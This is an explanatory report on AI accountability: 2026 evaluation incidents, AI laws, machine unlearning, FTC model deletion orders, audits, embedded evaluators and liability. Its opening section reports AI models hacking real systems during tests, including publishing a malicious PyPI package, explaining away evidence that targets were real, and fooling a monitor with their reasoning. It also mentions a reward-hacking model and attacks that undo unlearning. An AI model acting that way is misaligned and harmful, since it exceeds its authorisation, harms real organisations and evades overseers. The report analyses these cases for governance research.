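- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. Its written reasoning recognized that the company was real, and it attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise.
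- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model in a test. On this view, the fault lay in the set-up. The models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated, and they did what the exercise asked.

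Anthropic revised its explanation in September after a longer investigation. It still described the configuration error as the immediate cause, but it also identified a second failure in the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had taken harmful actions to finish a narrow task. The company also said it shouldn't have relied on the models' written reasoning to judge what the models believed.

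The but-for test can't settle where the harm is located, because a working barrier to the internet would have prevented the incidents, and a more cautious model might have too. But Anthropic could rerun the events with one thing changed, which accident investigators can rarely do.

First, it restarted the models partway through and edited what they saw. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior when the evidence that it was on the real internet got stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behavior in the original run was partly luck.

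Second, it put different models in the same situation. In a simulated exercise with a similar flaw, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Since the set-up was the same, the difference must come from the models. (The newer models may also have noticed that this exercise really was a simulation.)

A third test separated tendency from capability. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face and made each step easy enough for any of the models to do. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. Capability can't explain that difference, so it must come from the tendencies the models acquired in training.

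In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organizations. So this model could do harm without an accidental connection, although the institute's staff still chose to connect it.

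Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a choice during training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on impossible tasks where it earned a reward only by giving up without breaking any rules. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls this choice a mistake, although it says it hasn't found a single root cause for the model's behavior.

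The test set-up was the easiest place to prevent the four incidents, because a sealed network would have stopped them all, whichever model was used. That solution doesn't suit ordinary use, where people want AI agents to work on the internet. The model's tendencies matter much more there, as does software that checks its actions, though these checks can fail. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the monitor couldn't see that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

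### Rules for models and rules for uses

The main laws on dangerous capabilities apply to developers, and they use compute to decide which ones.

| Law | Stages it addresses | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training, weights and release | Developers of all such models, with stricter duties above $10^{25}$ operations | Above the threshold: test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents |
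| California's SB 53 | Training, weights and release, and the developer's own use of its models | Developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |

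The EU's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is planned to take effect on January 1, 2027.

None of these laws bans open weights or sets a level of capability that a model may not exceed. SB 53 requires developers to set their own capability thresholds in their safety plans and then follow those plans. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that the EU also largely trusts developers to evaluate their own models. Compute thresholds therefore do less than their critics sometimes suggest. They determine which companies must look for dangers, and those companies decide what counts as a danger.

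The laws are weakest against people who alter open weights. In the EU, these people take over the developer's duties only if they pass the one-third limit on computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 305 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, or about 0.06%. Someone who restored a dangerous ability to a model this way would be far below the limit.

A rule about uses could apply to that person, because making a biological weapon is a crime whatever tools somebody uses. But prosecution usually comes after the fact, and the threat of it may not deter someone planning a mass killing. Supporters of use rules therefore look for points downstream where a company can intervene before the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. That would cover most people who use open weights through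 a hosting company, but not someone who runs the model at home.

For biology, there is a better place to act further along, when someone orders materials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends screening synthetic DNA orders worldwide. Someone who has removed every safeguard from an open model may still need to buy materials, and the seller can check the order without knowing anything about AI. Hacking has no equivalent supplier to check, because the attacker needs only a computer. The closest thing to a downstream defense is fixing the vulnerable software, which Curl and Rozenshtein would class as strengthening defense rather than weakening offense.

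The 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing models, so rules about release or about businesses that deploy AI to customers wouldn't have applied yet. SB 53 does cover a developer's own use of its models, but most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death or injury, or a far larger disaster. Developers probably wouldn't have had to report the malicious package published on PyPI.

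## Removing something from a trained model

A developer that finds a problem before training can delete the documents involved from its dataset, but a trained model's weights have no entries to delete. This makes a complaint about the weights much harder to resolve than one about a stored file or an answer.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people call "unlearning", removal and suppression. Removal ends the influence of particular data on the model's weights, while suppression keeps particular content out of its outputs. A developer can achieve either without the other, so a repair that works may still not address the complaint.

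### Retraining without the data

The most reliable way to remove something from a trained model is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard" and judge methods that need less computation by how closely their results match those of retraining.

Retraining a model to remove something costs as much as the original training. Suppose a training run costs $50 million and 1,000 people a year ask the developer to remove their data. Retraining after every request would cost $50 billion a year. Retraining once a year would cost $50 million, or $50,000 per request, but some people would wait almost a year. California's privacy law generally gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

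The developer also has to decide what to delete. If a woman wants her photos removed, it isn't obvious whether that includes family photos or a stranger's picture with her in the background. Any copy the developer misses goes into the new model.

Even perfect removal doesn't guarantee anything about a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. The training data included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse but no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, and the model can still draw something that looks like him. Retraining a model without someone's data therefore addresses a complaint that the developer used the data without permission, but Disney would probably complain about the drawing.

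### Training in separate parts

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make retraining cheaper by preparing for it. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
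4. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

When someone asks for their record to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last copy saved before training on that record. The other models were never trained on it, so this removes the record's influence as completely as full retraining would.

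For example, a developer might divide 100,000 records into 20 shards of 5,000. One deletion then means retraining on at most 5,000 records, or 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as requests pile up, because they land in different shards. If $K$ requests arrive together and fall at random on $S$ shards, the share of shards the developer should expect to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

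With 20 shards, eight deletion requests affect about 34% of them and 60 affect about 95%. This fits the researchers' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

In tests of SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times as fast on a simple dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast. Accuracy there fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen only a twentieth of the data. Starting each model from one already trained on other data cut the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA can't then remove anything the earlier model learned.

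SISA suits a shop's sales forecasts better than a chatbot. A chatbot developer would have to train 20 weaker models and run all of them for every answer. Quotations from a famous book would be in every shard, so removing them would mean retraining all 20 models. The developer also has to choose SISA before training, so nobody can apply it to an already trained model such as Llama 3.

### Approximate unlearning

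Most unlearning methods for language models change the finished weights instead. A simple one runs the training rule backwards on the passages the model should forget:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial w} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{keep}}}{\partial w}$$

The plus sign moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those passages. The last term is ordinary training on other text, to protect the model's other abilities. This takes far less compute than retraining.

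If a model stops producing a passage after an attempt to remove it, the model may have lost the passage or may only have become unlikely to output it. Researchers can often tell which by training the model a little more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that Deeb and Roger published in 2024. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget 100 unrelated facts. A tester trains it again on 80 of them, then asks about the other 20. The 80 facts contain no information about the 20, so if the model answers correctly, the 20 were still in its weights. With leading unlearning methods, this kind of test recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

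Later tests had similar results. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, survived a short period of further training. Its own method held up best when that training used ordinary encyclopedia text, but training on documents related to the removed subject undid it. This is weaker evidence than the test with 80 and 20 facts, because a model can learn something new from related documents. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of one model's hazardous abilities, and that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. A customer can undo the unlearning by accident while fine-tuning the model for a harmless task.

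Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wanted to keep. The survey describes models that gave worse answers to harmless questions containing words from the unlearned material. A model that has unlearned a novelist's books might do badly on a question about a dentist with the same name.

One reply in defense of unlearning is that relearning matters less if the developer keeps control of the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* points out that the developer can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. This is a good answer for closed models, including ones that customers fine-tune through the developer's service.

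The other reply is that the methods are improving. In a test reported in *BLADE* (2026), a model had to forget 1% of a set of facts about invented authors. *BLADE*'s method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting those facts and keeping everything else, and the next best method scored 0.83. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made forgotten material return more slowly than several older methods did, and *Robust LLM Unlearning* reports a method that markedly reduced how much knowledge about hacking returned. But further training on the forgotten facts still weakened *BLADE*'s result, and *De-attribute to Forget* found that its method fell short of full retraining. The best current methods seem good at stopping a model from producing something in ordinary use, but much worse at preventing someone who has the weights from recovering it.

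Whether unlearning is enough depends on which legal test applies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* expects US courts to ask whether people can easily extract the work, and a closed model could pass that test after good unlearning. Bristows reports that the Munich court that ruled against Suno treated storing the songs in the model as an infringement in itself, so a model might still infringe there if unlearning had only hidden the work. The infringement would be harder to prove, though, because the court relied on songs that the model produced in response to simple prompts.

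### Filtering the outputs

An output filter is usually the cheapest fix and the fastest to install. If it works well, it can end a complaint about outputs.

A filter needs some way to recognize what it blocks. A developer that wants to stop its service from drawing Spider-Man probably needs a filter trained on pictures of Spider-Man, even if it has removed all such pictures from the image model's data. Filters also let some infringing images through and block some lawful ones. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing picture of Spider-Man will probably also block lawful parodies and pictures of some other heroes in red and blue.

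A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is a legal precedent for accepting this kind of repair. The court decided that when someone exercised the right to erasure against search results about them, Google only had to hide the links from people searching in the EU. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling didn't necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. A chatbot company could argue that filtering its model's output is also enough. The argument would be weaker for open weights, because anyone can download them, while Google never released its index.

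Even a perfect filter does not resolve a complaint about the weights. The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its models and to stop producing versions of them, and a filter would help Suno comply only with the second order.

### Withdrawing the model

A developer can also withdraw the model, which stops its outputs. If the developer deletes every copy of the weights, that also ends complaints about what they contain. But withdrawal is the least selective repair, because people who used the model for other purposes lose it too.

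| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | Complaint it answers | Complaint it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All the weights | Another training run | The data is in use without permission, or the weights hold it | The model still produces something similar |
| SISA | The weights of the affected shards | Less accuracy, and planning before training | The same as full retraining | The same as full retraining |
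| Approximate unlearning | Some or all of the weights, slightly | Some damage to other abilities | The model produces the material, and perhaps the weights hold it | The weights still hold it, if it comes back |
| Output filter | The system around the model | Some good outputs blocked | The service produces the material | The weights hold the material |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | The whole product | Outputs, and the weights if the developer deletes them | The developer copied the data in the first place |

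Deleting data cannot fix some harms. The hospital algorithm that favored white patients had to be retrained to predict illness instead of cost. Its training records were accurate, and removing any of them would not have helped.

### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model because of how the company obtained the data. This is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces them to a 2019 settlement over Cambridge Analytica's collection of Facebook users' data. The settlement covered algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data.

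Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had built with its users' photos. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement the World Privacy Forum quotes. Chopra added that the FTC had previously let companies in such cases keep their algorithms.

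The reasoning is that the company collected the photos to build a face recognition product. Once it has trained the model, it no longer needs the photos, so an order to delete only the photos would leave it with most of what it gained. On this view, the wrong happens at collection and the remedy applies to the weights, whether or not they have memorized any photo. The regulator therefore doesn't have to settle the technical question of memorization, which decides many copyright and privacy claims.

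According to the FTC, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed in 2022 to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) objects that nobody had accused Kurbo of training a model on the data. Having to destroy algorithms would have had little effect on the company if there was no model, so the objection is mainly about the precedent.

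Much of the wrong alleged in the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid occurred at deployment. The chain had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters without checking its accuracy, and staff searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also required the chain to delete the images and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

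#### Is this disproportionate?

The FTC's wording could have drastic results for a large language model. Suppose a developer trains on five billion documents and collected 5,000 of them, or one in a million, unlawfully. The model still came "in part" from those documents, so an order with this wording would require the developer to destroy the whole model. Bogen and colleagues similarly think that requiring a developer to erase a whole model because one person made a privacy request would probably be an extreme reading of the GDPR.

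The case for such orders is that the alternatives can be weak. The FTC can't fine a company for some first offenses, as PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains, so a company that only had to delete the raw data might still profit from the violation. The objection still seems right for general models, where the unlawful data contributed almost nothing. It is weak for a company like Everalbum, whose model depended on its users' photos. A regulator could order deletion when the data was essential to the model, and otherwise require the company to leave the data out of the next version.

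#### Orders since 2025

The FTC seems to be moving away from requiring companies to delete data and algorithms. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "more extreme measures", though he said all options were still on the table. The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid, released the same day, didn't require any deletion, and neither did its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

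But the OkCupid case did end with deleted models. In 2014 the site gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of anything, but in April 2026 the company confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

At least one regulator outside the United States has ordered a company to delete a model. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2025), ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for their App Store purchases. Alipay had built it from data about users of Kakao Pay, a payment app, who hadn't properly consented. Most of them didn't use Kakao Pay with Apple. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that a Seoul court upheld the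 regulator's sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026, but that case wasn't about the order against Alipay. The scoring model was narrow and relied on the unlawful data, so destroying it was much easier to justify than destroying a chatbot would be.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

None of these repairs changes open weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January, 10,000 people download it, and in June the developer learns that it gives out a woman's home address. Retraining or unlearning produces a new file but doesn't alter the downloaded copies. A filter works only on the servers where somebody installs it. Withdrawing the model stops new downloads from the developer's page, and a hosting company can replace the file for customers who run the model on its servers, but the 10,000 copies still work.

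The developer can ask people to switch to the repaired version. If 90% do, 1,000 old copies remain, and anyone who wants the address has a reason to keep one. That person could also ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers, so the repair might help them find what the developer removed.

A deletion order has the same limit. Rite Aid could pass on the FTC's instructions because it knew which companies it had worked with. The developer of an open model usually doesn't know who downloaded it, and even if its license requires people to delete old versions, it can't check whether they have.

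Unlearning dangerous or private material before publishing a model's weights doesn't reliably remove it, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and may be able to reverse the unlearning. A developer that finds such material just before release can unlearn it quickly and accept that risk, or delay the release and retrain without it.

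## What audits can show at each stage

When a developer says it has repaired a model, people outside the company may want to check. An audit is a structured check of an AI system, and what it can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, which the auditor can examine and fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's test results.

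| Stage | A question for the auditor | Access it requires | What that access can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Did the developer use this person's data? | The dataset and records of its sources | Whether the model kept any of it |
| Training | Which choice made the model behave this way? | Training logs, code and checkpoints | How the model behaves after a customer alters it |
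| Weights | What could the model do without its safeguards? | The weights | How people use the model |
| Deployment | Which settings and filters produced this decision? | Configuration and usage logs | Whether the model is safe without those filters |
| Outputs | Does the service treat one group worse? | Queries or outcome statistics | Why it does so |

### What the developer collected

An auditor who has the dataset can search it for a name or a sentence from a novel. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found child abuse material that others had overlooked. If the dataset is closed, the auditor depends on the developer to hand over the right files. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search training data on computers it provided. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some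 of their search results, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed this claim.

The public gets much less information about training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. Under the European Commission's template, a developer names the main public datasets it used and says whether it also used licensed material or its users' data. It must also list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

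A newspaper can use this summary to check whether a developer scraped its site. But a gardening club's website would probably be too small to be listed, so a woman whose address the club published there couldn't use the summary to find out whether the site was scraped. A novelist wouldn't learn much either, because the summary lists domains and datasets but not the works in them.

### Can a model prove what it was trained on?

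An author without access to the dataset might try to find out from the model whether their text was in it, and the usual method is a membership test. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the task as deciding whether a record was in a model's training data, given the record and black-box access to the model. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, so the simplest test flags a text if its loss is below a threshold.

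To convince a judge, the author needs to know the test's false-positive rate, or how often it flags a text that the developer never used. Suppose the rate is 5%, and 1,000 authors whose books the developer never used all run the test. About 50 will get a positive result and wrongly accuse the developer. If nobody knows the rate, the judge can't tell how much weight to give a positive result.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish, after a commercial model has been trained, how often a test would wrongly flag a book as training data. The direct way to measure this rate would be to train the same model many times without the book and count how often the test flags it anyway. Each training run would be expensive, and the method would require the developer's code and training data. An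 author with access to that data could search it for the book instead of using the test.

Researchers have tried cheaper ways to estimate the rate. One is to run the test on books published after the model's training data ended, which can't have been in that data. But newer books differ from older ones in style and mention later events, so the test may be detecting a book's age instead of whether the model was trained on it. Comparing works published just before and just after the cut-off date avoids most of this problem. However, that comparison doesn't measure the rate for older works, and the developer may have collected that source long before the cut-off.

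Another test compares the published text with versions that the author could have published instead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would then flag a book that the developer never used.

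Rezaei and Liu had already found a related weakness in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They showed that such tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble something in the training data, which would let a developer discredit the auditor in court. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and other researchers did train many comparison models, with up to a billion weights each, but in realistic settings their test still had less than a 70% chance of ranking a used text above an unused one. Guessing would give 50%.

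The extraction experiments on whole books also used newer books for comparison, but Zhang and colleagues' objection does little to weaken their results. Those experiments tested for long exact passages, and the gap between old and new books was far too large for differences in style to explain.

#### Evidence that does work

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in its own pages before anyone collects them. Suppose a newspaper picks a nine-digit number at random and puts it in the code of an article's web page, where no reader will see it. Later, it checks how probable the model finds that number compared with the other possible numbers. If the model never saw the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance that it ranks in the top $k$ of $N$ possible numbers is therefore

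$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

If the actual number ranks among the top million out of a billion, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.1%. The number has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, which would cause the Harry Potter problem again.

The second is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words that a model learns when it trains on the text. Watermarking requires software to choose the words, which few novelists would accept, so it suits text that a company generates automatically. The third is extraction, which means getting the model to write out a long passage. A model is very unlikely to do this if the passage was not in its training data.

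Canaries and watermarks don't help with works that are already online, and a developer could strip out hidden text before training. Extraction works only for text that a model has memorized. Richard Kadrey, for example, would get very little proof from it because Llama memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*. An author in that position has to get the developer's records, usually through a lawsuit.

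### What happened during training

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the training stage as hard to investigate and suggest that developers collect evidence during it. Anthropic's account of the 2026 break-ins shows why this matters. An auditor who saw only the released version of Claude Mythos 5 could have found that it was reckless, but not that the company had passed over a version trained to give up on impossible tasks.

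Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, makes the same case about timing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says a check of the final model couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally before release, sometimes for months, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's general point seems right, though final tests still matter for harms that begin when customers get access.

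Training records contain only what the developer chose to log, and they can't show how a customer's later fine-tuning will change the model.

### Is querying the model enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system and observing its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but there are far too many possible inputs to prove that none exists. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 randomly chosen questions and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.03%, because at that rate the auditor would get the same result about 5% of the time. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would then give about 30,000 harmful answers daily.

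The results of querying a model depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask, and a developer that knows those questions can train the model to pass without fixing the flaw. Querying also can't show which part of a system caused a response. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

An auditor who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to see whether hidden abilities return, as researchers do to test unlearning. The auditor can also calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and so find strange-looking prompts that a person would never try. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts found this way on an open model and then reused.

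Examining a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If an auditor finds no trace inside the model of whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter them than a thousand neutral answers. They acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

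Some writers defend black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, and notes that it lets auditors repeat queries easily, use the same method on any kind of model, and see what the system would do in practice. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, wrote in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024) that the paper by Casper and colleagues shows what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia.

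The two sides are partly answering different questions. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool selects fewer women needs its results for men and women, and the weights would add little. To show that a model can't help someone make a weapon, an auditor needs much more than the model's answers. A company can pass the easier audit and advertise it as the harder one, so Casper and colleagues are right that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

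#### Secrecy and security

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let somebody steal the weights. In 2021 Google, while lobbying on a draft of the AI Act, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but take the risk of leaks seriously and suggest three kinds of protection:

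- **Technical:** the auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return the result, so the weights never leave. Designing this well is an unsolved problem, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
- **Physical:** the auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.
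- **Legal:** the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and faces penalties for breaking it, as financial auditors do.

They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

The security worry is real. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May. It believes none of them obtained sensitive information. Evaluators who hold secrets from several developers would be an attractive target, which is a good reason for them to work on the developers' own computers.

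### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a real-world test of auditing by outcomes. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish the results, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, which the auditor can calculate without seeing the model.

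For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare how often each group scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. This can hide a large disparity. In the earlier example with 200 applicants, the ratio might be about 0.7 at the median, but it is 0.30 if the employer interviews only the top 13.

Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

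Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's own auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Even an honest audit describes a system at only one moment. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that developers keep updating weights and safeguards while deployers change prompts and documents, so a system may be different a week after a regulator inspects it. A rejected applicant would need the log from the day of the decision, showing the version, filters and cut-off in use.

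### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, the company lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

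OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of two of these agreements appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access much like an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
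| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

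METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but says OpenAI seems to be retreating from Altman's promise.

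The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, since Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. Transluce can examine at least one such model, but only OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings. Transluce can still disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

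Funding is another problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

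These evaluators can examine training, weights and a developer's internal use of its models far better than outsiders could before, but they won't see what a hiring vendor or an employer does with a model afterwards.

### Which stages the rules cover

Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, by six stages of an AI system's life, from planning to monitoring. The documents mention risks most often at deployment and at operation and monitoring, and less often at data collection and processing. Some risks, such as privacy and security, appear at every stage. The researchers conclude that current rules focus more on controls at later stages than on early intervention, and they recommend more attention to data collection.

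Counting mentions is a rough measure, because a law may describe a risk at deployment, where people get hurt, and still place the duty on the developer. But if the pattern is right, auditors will often have little evidence from the early stages. A regulator can test a chatbot's answers again next year, but if nobody required the developer to record where it got a file or why it chose a label, that information may no longer exist.

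## Who can be held liable for each stage

A person who sues over an AI harm usually has to show that someone owed them a duty and breached it, that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates, and that there is a defendant they can find and sue. The stage of the pipeline they blame affects each of these requirements.

In the pharmacy example, the child's parents could sue the chain over how it deployed the system. The rule requiring a pharmacist creates a duty, the chain breached it by skipping the pharmacist, and any court would recognize the child's illness as a loss. If the parents sued the developer over its data, they would have to persuade a judge that developers owe the public a duty to remove old medical pages. They would also have to show that the pages caused the illness even though the chain ignored the rule.

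| Stage | Likely defendant | Breach to prove | Element most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developer, or whoever assembled the dataset | It took the data unlawfully or carelessly | Loss, because nobody may be worse off yet |
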